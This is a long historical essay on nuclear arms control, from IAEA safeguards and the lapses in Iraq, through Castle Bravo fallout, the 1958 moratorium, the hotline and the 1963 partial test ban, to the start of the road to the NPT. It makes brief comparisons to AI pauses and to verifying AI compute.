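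Approving the standard text did not bring the largest industries under inspection. Japan, West Germany and four other Euratom members without nuclear weapons had signed the NPT but refused to ratify it until they knew exactly what inspection would involve. Euratom wanted to do the inspections itself, with the IAEA only spot-checking its work. Under the compromise, both organisations would inspect, but the agreement did not enter into force until February 1977. Japan's agreement followed in December.

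### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT for about two decades when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check reactors and highly enriched fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union. The buildings they inspected stood at one end of the site, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest. Apparently from 1981, Iraq worked behind the bank and elsewhere to enrich uranium for bombs and to design the bombs.

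After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. By October they had found three secret enrichment programmes. The head of the UN commission on Iraq's weapons estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months. The ordinary safeguards had worked as designed, since there had been no significant diversion from the declared programme, but they could not reveal a programme that used undeclared material. They also had a weakness at the declared sites. During the war Iraq had planned to seize the safeguarded fuel just after one of the twice-yearly inspections and make a single bomb from it. Fischer thinks the plan implausible, but it showed that the agency should have based the frequency of inspections on the total bomb-usable material in the country rather than the amount at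 each reactor.

Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the board in July 1991 that finding secret programmes required intelligence from governments, a right to visit suspect sites at short notice, and support from the Security Council. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the standard agreement. States that accept it must report more, including exports of specified equipment, and let inspectors visit a wider range of places at short notice and take environmental samples. States can still refuse to sign it, and inspectors still need some idea of where to look. This is the clearest case in the agency's history of a crisis forcing a reform, although the war began over Kuwait and the reform took almost six more years.

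### The lag from founding to working inspection

| Step | Date | Years from founding | Years from Trinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's speech | 8 Dec 1953 | 3.6 before it | 8.4 |
| Statute in force | 29 July 1957 | 0 | 12.0 |
| First general safeguards system | 31 Jan 1961 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Revised system | Sept 1965 | 8.2 | 20.2 |
| Standard comprehensive agreement approved | Spring 1971 | 13.7 | 25.7 |
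| Comprehensive agreement with Euratom in force | 21 Feb 1977 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
| Comprehensive agreement with Japan in force | 2 Dec 1977 | 20.3 | 32.4 |
| Additional Protocol approved | May 1997 | 39.8 | 51.8 |

Comprehensive safeguards therefore took about 14 years from the agency's founding to exist on paper, and about 20 to reach the main industrial countries without the bomb. Mexico accepted safeguards on its whole programme sooner, in September 1968, 11 years after the agency's founding, under a Latin American treaty. Measuring the delay only to the signing of the NPT, 23 years after Trinity, omits nearly a decade in which inspection arrangements for West Germany and Japan were still being negotiated or awaiting ratification.

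Political disagreement probably caused more of the delay than technical difficulty. The technical doubts were real, and one American task force in the 1950s thought a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. But the first safeguards system, which covered only small reactors, took three and a half years, while a committee finished the far more ambitious 1971 agreement in about nine months. By then both superpowers wanted safeguards, and the agency had a decade of practice.

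### Did Atoms for Peace help spread the bomb?

Critics of the programme say it gave countries much of what they needed to make nuclear weapons. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton said only a social psychologist could explain why the owners of these weapons thought that spreading the industry behind them would make the world safer.

India is the strongest evidence for the charge. In 1956 its negotiators opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which India planned to use in a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water in return for promises of peaceful use, but without IAEA inspection. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and described the explosion as peaceful. Civil help can also train people. Brazilian engineers who worked with imported German enrichment technology reportedly used the experience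 in a separate, uninspected programme.

NEI Magazine, a trade journal, adds that Atoms for Peace gave political cover to the largest nuclear build-up in American history. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, but it was already growing fast before the speech, and a different speech seems unlikely to have stopped it.

Fischer defends the programme, but he was hardly neutral, since he helped negotiate the agency's Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years. He argues that governments could slow the spread of nuclear technology but not stop it, and that a country's view of its own security decided whether it built a bomb. Canada had the means to build one in the 1940s and 1950s and chose not to. Some of the most consequential foreign help also came from outside Atoms for Peace. France gave Israel a reactor and reprocessing technology after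 the Suez crisis, and the Soviet Union trained Chinese weapons scientists.

His other argument is that later treaties depended on the agency. At the 1956 conference, Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed letting any state ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. The more cynical delegates thought no sane government would make such a request. That clause became a legal basis for inspection under the NPT. The treaty's negotiators could have created a new inspectorate, but the experience of 1957 to 1961 suggests that it would not have been ready as quickly.

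Atoms for Peace probably made India's bomb easier to build and also made the NPT easier to enforce. Its worst mistake was to expand nuclear supply faster than inspection. The United States began signing cooperation agreements in 1955, six years before the IAEA had any general safeguards rules. The main supplier countries agreed only after the Gulf War to require safeguards on a customer's entire nuclear programme before exporting to it.

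## Fallout: from the Castle Bravo test to the 1958 test moratorium

While governments were negotiating the IAEA's statute, a separate argument began over the radioactive debris from nuclear tests. Pressure to stop testing had been building since March 1954, when the American Castle Bravo test went badly wrong. It led the three nuclear powers to begin a test moratorium in November 1958, without a superpower confrontation forcing them to do so.

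### The Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a UN trust territory under American administration. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

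The physical cause of the error is still in dispute. The device used a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride, in which neutrons turn lithium into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. About 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to scientists underestimating how much this fuel would add to the explosion. In the most common version of this account, they overlooked the tritium that the lithium-7 would produce. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls the lithium-7 explanation false. The American government was still keeping the real reason secret in 2014, according to the National Security Archive.

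The unexpected yield made the fallout worse but did not cause it. In *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) point out that the designers had warned the test's scientific leaders on 18 February that 15 megatons was possible. They also argue that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the expected yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar size. The bigger problem was that Bravo was detonated on a coral reef. Its fireball sucked up some ten million tons of coral, which fell back quickly, coated in radioactive material. For four of the six tests in the series, the planners put the device on a barge, partly to reduce local fallout, but Bravo needed measuring equipment fixed to land.

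An earlier hydrogen test, in 1952, had produced little fallout nearby, so the planners saw no need to move the islanders beforehand. According to *The Bravo Accident*, they calculated that debris would take at least 12 hours to reach Rongelap or Rongerik, the nearest inhabited atolls, and would have decayed to safe levels by then. The debris arrived within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 island residents received excessive doses. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own men, but the people of Rongelap had to wait two days.

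The fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area. The Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone from radiation. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, compared with a limit of 3.9 for Atomic Energy Commission staff. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The National Security Archive says radiation possibly aggravated his liver disease. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) are certain that radiation played a role in his death.

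### Denials, and the first call for a halt

The test became an international scandal when the boat returned to port on 14 March. At a press conference on 31 March, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind and said the boat had been inside the danger area. Both statements were wrong. On 9 April the task force that ran the test told the commission's headquarters that the winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. Strauss also alarmed the public by saying that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

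In Tokyo, American specialists refused to tell the crew's doctors what the radioactive ash contained, citing security. The US embassy asked whether any of the fishermen had communist connections, and the Japanese foreign ministry found none. On 20 April, representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests or at least require precautions and compensation. The United States replied that there was "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". Kunkle and Ristvet dispute some later claims about thyroid disease but conclude that the people of Rongelap, especially the children, clearly suffered medically. The islanders went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they no longer trusted assurances that the atoll was safe.

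In the weeks after Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. On 30 April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against one because they believed that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union could catch up by accepting a halt and then breaking it. Eisenhower was more interested. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May, and he suggested that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, so testing continued, and the halt did not come until 1958.

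### Strontium-90 and the dispute over small doses

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It cited the Japanese fishermen as proof of how far fallout could travel, but its main demand was that governments renounce war. The campaign against testing focused more on the danger from strontium-90, a radioactive isotope in fallout. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, it passes from contaminated grass into cows' milk and then into children's growing bones. Soviet scientists, who began regular measurements in the mid-1950s, found about as much strontium-90 in western Russia as in the eastern United States.

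The best-known measurements came too late to affect the 1958 decision to pause testing. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth that December, after the moratorium had started, and published their first results in 1961. Their survey confirmed that strontium-90 was building up in young children and helped win support for the 1963 treaty.

It was much harder to establish how much harm these quantities did. Large doses cause illness that a doctor can recognise, as on the Lucky Dragon, but a cancer caused by a small dose looks like any other cancer, so scientists had to extrapolate from higher doses. If the risk is proportional to the dose, even at low doses, a tiny risk to each person still means many deaths among hundreds of millions of people. If doses below some threshold are harmless, fallout may have killed almost nobody outside the Pacific.

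Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller maintained that the doses Americans received were fairly harmless. Teller added that more tests would lead to bombs with less fallout. In public the Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing damaged health, while its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. The tests also produced radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid, but the commission's scientists did not begin to look closely at it until the 1960s. The commission eventually conceded that even low levels of radiation do harm.

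Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by two American health agencies that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The figure rests on a disputed extrapolation, and nobody can identify individual victims. Critics of testing were probably right that it was killing people, though in the 1950s neither side could say how many.

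Experts even disagreed about how to make a test safer. Willard Libby, a scientist who became an atomic energy commissioner, argued that heavy debris would bring radioactivity down near the test site and spare the rest of the world. In 1956 he insisted on loading sand onto the barges that carried the bombs. Kunkle and Ristvet say the sand made no perceptible difference.

### Public opinion

In polls, American support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, 219 of them Soviet. In Britain the Labour opposition had called for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests as early as 1954.

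These figures show that opinion changed before policy did, but they are weaker evidence of how much the issue mattered to people. Adlai Stevenson campaigned for a test ban in the 1956 presidential election and lost heavily to Eisenhower. In June 1957, with public support near its height, the Soviet Union proposed a moratorium of two or three years with monitoring stations but no inspections on the ground. Eisenhower liked the idea at first, but changed his mind after Strauss, Teller and other scientists told him that the Soviet Union could test in secret and that the United States needed more tests to develop a "clean" bomb.

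### The Conference of Experts

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Eisenhower responded by giving his science advisers a much larger role. He could now get technical advice from people other than Strauss and the weapons laboratories. In April 1958 the advisers reported that a halt to testing after that year's planned American tests would preserve the country's technical lead for at least several years. Four years earlier the Joint Chiefs had cited the same lead as an argument against stopping.

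The Soviet government announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests. The timing was awkward for Washington, because the United States was about to begin a large test series. Before deciding on a moratorium, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask a conference of scientists whether a ban could be verified.

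Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July and finished their report in the third week of August. They examined the traces that an explosion leaves:

- **Radioactive debris.** The CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban* reports that ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere by sampling fallout 5 to 20 days later. Aircraft could collect a better sample within two to five days if they knew roughly where to look.
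- **Radio signals.** Explosions on or above the ground emit a pulse that instruments can pick up at great distances, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from lightning.
- **Sound waves.** Instruments can record these in the air and in the oceans.
- **Seismic waves.** These were the main evidence of an underground test, and they can resemble those of an earthquake.

The experts recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* said at the time. Burr and Montford say the network was meant to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look like deep underground tests of about five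 kilotons. Inspectors might have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one.

The conference treated detection as a scientific problem, which let the governments agree on something while they still disagreed about disarmament. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. But the experts had not settled who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors, and the governments disagreed most on these points.

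The technical agreement did not last long either. In January 1959 the White House announced that data from the latest American underground tests showed the experts had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford say this conclusion was mistaken. By the late 1960s seismologists could meet the standard negotiators had wanted, but by then the nuclear powers were routinely testing underground.

### Why Eisenhower and Khrushchev stopped

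In explaining Eisenhower's decision, Burr and Montford emphasise foreign opinion and the political pressure that followed the Soviet announcement. Another explanation is the advice he received after Sputnik, which gave him military reasons to stop testing and some confidence that compliance with a ban could be checked. He also hoped, as he said in early 1959, that an inspection system would open Soviet society to qualified outside observers.

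Eisenhower rejected the Soviet offer of 1957 when most Americans already favoured a ban, so public alarm alone does not explain the timing. Over the following year, the advice he received and the Soviet position both changed. Public opinion still mattered, because a one-sided Soviet halt would have embarrassed Washington far less if nobody had cared about fallout. Most likely, public opinion made it politically harder to keep testing, and the new advice made stopping look safe. This is an inference from the order of events and from what officials said in private, and polls cannot show how much weight Eisenhower gave to public opinion or to the advice.

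Public opinion at home probably mattered little to Khrushchev. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had led the Soviet bomb programme, failed to persuade him to stop testing in 1958. An explosion at a Soviet nuclear plant in September 1957 had forced 10,000 people from their homes, but Soviet leaders did not share their scientists' worries about radiation. Some historians see the Soviet test ban proposals, which began in 1955, as part of an effort to improve relations with the West. The timing of the 1958 halt suggests that propaganda was also a motive. The two motives are compatible, and both depended on foreign opposition to testing.

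British governments quietly resisted a test ban until Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the US Congress had approved closer nuclear cooperation in 1958.

### Nearly three years without tests

All three countries hurried to carry out more tests in September and October 1958. Negotiations for a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and testing stopped a few days later. (France was not part of the arrangement and began its own tests in 1960.)

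By the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests, which would stay under a moratorium. Two questions remained for the Paris summit in May: how many inspections each country would accept, and how long the moratorium would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the resulting crisis ended the chance of agreement at the summit, delaying arms control.

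The moratorium had opponents in both governments. Early in Kennedy's presidency, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department wanted to resume testing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev was under similar pressure from his own military. Despite world opinion, he broke the moratorium first, on 1 September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times the yield of Bravo and still the largest ever. It caused much less contamination than Bravo because the fireball did not touch the ground.

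The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962. The three nuclear powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. At that average rate they would have held about 160 between November 1958 and the end of 1962, so the moratorium may have postponed tests without reducing their number. The comparison is rough because the 1961–62 count includes underground tests and the pace had been rising before the moratorium.

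The moratorium spared the world nearly three years of new fallout from the three powers and gave negotiators time to narrow their differences. But, like the voluntary pauses that AI companies have announced, it lasted only as long as each participant wanted it to. The talks continued for a few months after it ended and closed in January 1962, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The three governments still disagreed about inspections for underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty would not cover.

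## The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the 1963 test ban

About nine months after the Geneva talks closed, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months of that crisis they had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. This episode is the best evidence for the idea that governments learn from near-disasters. The documents support that idea for the hotline, but much less clearly for the test ban, since Britain and the United States had proposed a similar treaty seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles.

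### Slow messages in October 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy's advisers told him that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy outlining a way to end the crisis. Soviet ships would carry no weapons to Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade, and the Soviet military specialists there would no longer be needed. A messenger took the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy's translation is marked 7 p.m., which was noon in Washington, and the White House received it at 9:15 that evening, Washington time, according to the copy of the telegram in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962). The letter took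 about eleven and a half hours to reach the president, of which translation at the embassy took at most a little over two.

By the weekend both leaders were using faster, public channels. Kennedy's reply on the evening of 27 October went to Moscow by cable, but his staff also gave the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press (Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*). Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance the next day. Kennedy answered the broadcast because, he explained, the official text had not yet reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Broadcasting was quick, but it let allies, generals and voters follow the bargaining.

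Slow communication was only part of the problem. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, points out that Kennedy's team also received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. A faster link alone would not have resolved the contradiction.

### The hotline

According to Miller, a direct link had been proposed without success as early as 1958. In April 1962 an American draft treaty proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general, and in July the Soviet Union proposed something similar. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* explains that nothing came of these proposals because both belonged to plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate its measures from the rest of its plan.

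After the crisis, both governments were willing to consider the hotline on its own. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a paper on reducing the risk of accidental war and suggested that governments could adopt its measures one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963. The two countries signed the memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August, ten months after the end of the crisis. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

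The hotline was not a red telephone but a link between teleprinters, which print text typed at the other end. Text is slower than speech but easier to translate accurately. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*, the Americans sent four machines to the Kremlin and received four made in East Germany, which they put in the Pentagon rather than the White House. The two sides also exchanged encoding devices. Washington's first message was the typing exercise about the quick brown fox. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to a passage by the historian David Kahn reproduced by the Danish peace organisation Det danske Fredsakademi.

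Kennedy never used the hotline, though it carried several messages about his assassination in November 1963, according to *In Case of Emergency the Washington Moscow Hotline Turns 50*. Leaders first used it in an international crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages. FAS credits the hotline with preventing possible misunderstandings about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

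Miller's account of the same messages is less reassuring. Johnson told Kosygin that he too wanted a ceasefire, but Kosygin complained that Israel was not doing what Johnson said it would. On 10 June Kosygin warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Neither side had used it in the tense weeks before the war. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used it during the war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

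The hotline therefore sped up communication but could not make either side's messages calmer or more truthful. It cost little, revealed almost no secrets and left both arsenals untouched, which helps explain why the need for faster communication was the easiest lesson of the crisis to act on. The hotline is the nearest nuclear equivalent of the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026.

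### How many inspections?

The test ban was much harder to negotiate because the dispute over distinguishing underground tests from earthquakes continued. The United States wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year to deter cheating, while the Soviet Union maintained that each country's own instruments were enough. An official American history in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025) gives this disagreement as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963.

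In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed yearly number of visits, so that the two sides would not have to vote on each one. They then spent four years arguing about the number. The figures below come from Burr and Montford, except the American figure of seven, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives as Washington's position in early 1963.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
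|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 a year | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | No new offer |
| November 1961 | Still insisted on inspection | None |
| August 1962 | Number left open | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| By spring 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | None, if underground tests stayed legal | None |

In 1960 the American figure of 20 inspections a year represented a fifth of the roughly 100 tremors above an agreed size that instruments in and around the Soviet Union would fail to identify each year. If five of those 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have about a two in three chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, and about a one in seven chance with three. Good intelligence could improve these odds, but inspectors might also go to the right place and find nothing, which one American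 adviser at Geneva thought very likely.

The estimate of 100 tremors was doubtful because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for years. By July 1962 Vela, an American research programme, had shown that fewer tremors could be mistaken for nuclear tests than Washington had thought. This probably helped bring down the American figure, but the Soviet government argued that the same results made inspection unnecessary.

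Daley, who is interested in how governments might verify limits on AI, observes that the figures of three and seven inspections a year were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not scientific results. He also argues that an inspection that reassures one side may reveal secrets the other has good reason to protect, and that the same would be true of monitoring the computers used to train AI models.

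Khrushchev certainly saw inspection as a cover for spying. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted to "introduce spies into the USSR", and that he would not add a single visit to his offer. A few months earlier Soviet security officers had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to Britain and the United States. In his memoirs Khrushchev admitted another reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of spying had some basis, since American officials had discussed the intelligence value of getting observers into the country.

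A misunderstanding made it harder to agree on inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy at the end of 1962 that he would accept inspection in principle. He claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October, two days after the missile crisis ended, that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied this, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev may sincerely have thought he was meeting an American offer, while Kennedy's officials thought they were the ones making a concession by lowering their demand to between eight and ten. Talks in New York in January 1963 failed. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on a number would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

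### From Kennedy's speech to the Moscow treaty

In the spring of 1963 the prospects for a full ban looked poor. Conservatives in both American parties thought the proposed inspections were too weak. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing in every environment, and their public opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara nevertheless thought a ban would make the United States safer.

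Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan agreed in secret letters to hold new talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for a reduction in Cold War tension and said the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries refrained. Norman Cousins, an editor who had met Khrushchev privately several times, influenced the speech, which included some of Cousins's phrases. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

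On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would make inspection irrelevant. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July, with Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham Britain. According to Harriman's telegram in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would permit none. Harriman and Hailsham replied that they preferred a full ban but would accept one limited to those three environments.

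Leaving out underground tests removed the inspection problem because each country could detect the other kinds from abroad, using methods the Geneva experts had reviewed in 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor for itself. Khrushchev rejected the offer, but it meant that the West had stopped asking for inspectors, at least for atmospheric tests, more than a year before the missile crisis.

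The negotiators finished the text by late July. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which the Western side put off by saying it had to consult its allies. The right to withdraw took longer to settle. The Americans wanted to be able to leave if China tested, but Soviet foreign minister Gromyko would not allow any mention of nuclear explosions. The two sides agreed on "extraordinary events" that jeopardised a country's supreme interests, a formula that reappeared in the 1972 agreement on missiles.

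The foreign ministers of the three countries signed the treaty on 5 August. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs by accepting their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, which helped secure the Senate's vote of 80 to 19. The United States also kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests. This programme cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total before Congress ended it in 1993.

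### How much did the crisis matter?

Burr and Montford think the danger of October 1962 made both governments more interested in a test ban. Khrushchev's acceptance of inspection in principle two months later fits this view, although he gave Dean's supposed offer as the reason. But he accepted inspection as part of a full ban, which never came about, and he kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis.

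The idea of a partial ban also predated the crisis. Eisenhower had offered an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and on 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented drafts of both a full treaty and one limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. A month later Khrushchev (1962) replied to Kennedy's suggestion that they try to reach agreement on testing by 1 January 1963, and promised that "we will not make you wait". The letter shows that the two leaders were discussing a test ban before the crisis, but it is poor evidence of Khrushchev's intentions, because he was secretly sending missiles to Cuba when he wrote it.

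Alarm over fallout had made atmospheric testing politically damaging for both sides since the mid-1950s. That alarm helps explain why a ban on atmospheric tests was worth signing even though underground testing continued, but not why Khrushchev signed in 1963 rather than 1959 or 1961. The wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb also helps explain the ban but not its timing. State Department analysts thought as early as 1958 that the Soviet Union saw a test ban as an easy way to hinder new nuclear powers. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany, and about an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that would involve Western European allies. Kennedy worried most about China. In March 1963 he said that by the 1970s the United States might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

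The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the treaty's timing better. Chinese and Soviet leaders held bitter talks in Moscow at about the time of Harriman's visit. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate on an issue people cared about. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" when China held its first test. Kennedy had also told Harriman to explore joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints.

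The Sino-Soviet split and the missile crisis are hard to separate as causes. Chinese leaders had denounced Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba, so the crisis deepened the split. The American discussions from early 1963 that Burr and Montford summarise mostly concern inspections, the spread of nuclear weapons and opposition at home. This suggests that American officials were not simply reacting to Cuba, although people rarely write down a motive they all share. There is much less evidence of what Soviet leaders said to each other.

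The two earlier confrontations during the test ban talks set them back. The U-2 affair in 1960 ended the chance of a treaty at the Paris summit, and the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961. A frightening crisis was therefore not enough to produce agreement. In 1963, unlike in 1960 and 1961, both governments had a text they could accept and their own reasons to sign it.

Without the missile crisis, the hotline would probably have come years later. Both governments had already endorsed the idea, but only as part of disarmament plans that were making no progress. They might have taken it up in 1971, when the delegations negotiating limits on strategic weapons also worked on measures against accidental war. That date is a guess, but the hotline is a convincing example of a step prompted by a crisis, because after October 1962 the Americans changed their proposal and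 the Soviets agreed to treat the link separately from disarmament plans.

A partial test ban was probably within reach in 1963 or soon afterwards even without the crisis. The treaty matched earlier Western offers, both sides could verify it, and the break with China gave Khrushchev a new reason to accept. The crisis may have brought the treaty forward by making Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to deal with each other. But even a short delay could have mattered a great deal, because Kennedy died in November 1963, and in October 1964 Khrushchev lost power and China tested its first bomb. If the two leaders had not agreed in 1963, their successors might have taken much longer.

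### What the treaty changed

The treaty's main benefit was to public health. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before signing it, according to the National Security Archive (2013). They then stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive particles in the air declined substantially. France and China refused to sign and together carried out about 70 atmospheric tests, with France continuing until 1974 and China until 1980.

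Testing did not slow down after the treaty. The United States had held only 22 underground tests between 1951 and 1958, and the Soviet Union none. After 1963 both routinely tested underground, and each carried out more nuclear tests than it had before the treaty. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to continue developing weapons, since they could now do so without the fallout that had turned the public against testing.

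Underground tests also leaked. The treaty prohibited any explosion that sent radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, but the negotiators had not agreed on what counted as debris. The United States counted gases as well as particles, while the Soviet Union counted only particles. In January 1965 American aircraft and other monitors in the Far East collected material from a Soviet test, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. The worst American leak came in December 1970, when a test called Baneberry sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high and Canada detected particles from it. The United States stopped underground testing for six months to improve containment.

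Neither government wanted these incidents to turn the public against testing or endanger the treaty. They complained to each other privately and followed what one American official called a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise leaks. Monitoring detected many violations, or at least possible ones, but the two governments chose to play them down.

The treaty placed no limit on the number of weapons, and the superpowers' combined arsenal kept growing. Harriman and Hailsham had said they wanted the treaty to be a first step towards a full test ban, but the National Security Archive finds no serious attempt to revive a full ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. The partial ban had probably removed much of the public pressure for a full one by removing most of the fallout.

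## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty was reached by 1968

The test ban of 1963 left countries without nuclear weapons free to build them. Ireland had asked the United Nations in 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but governments did not sign a treaty to do so until July 1968. By then the number of nuclear powers had risen from three to five. The United States and the Soviet Union had both endorsed the aim by 1961, but for most of the next five years they could not agree whether American allies, above all West Germany, could share control of nuclear weapons through NATO.

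### From the Irish resolutions to China's test

Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, campaigned at the United Nations from 1958 to 1961 for a resolution that every country could accept. American diplomats opposed him at first, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* identifies NATO's plans for sharing nuclear weapons as his main obstacle. Those plans were meant to reassure European allies who, after Sputnik, doubted the American promise to defend them.

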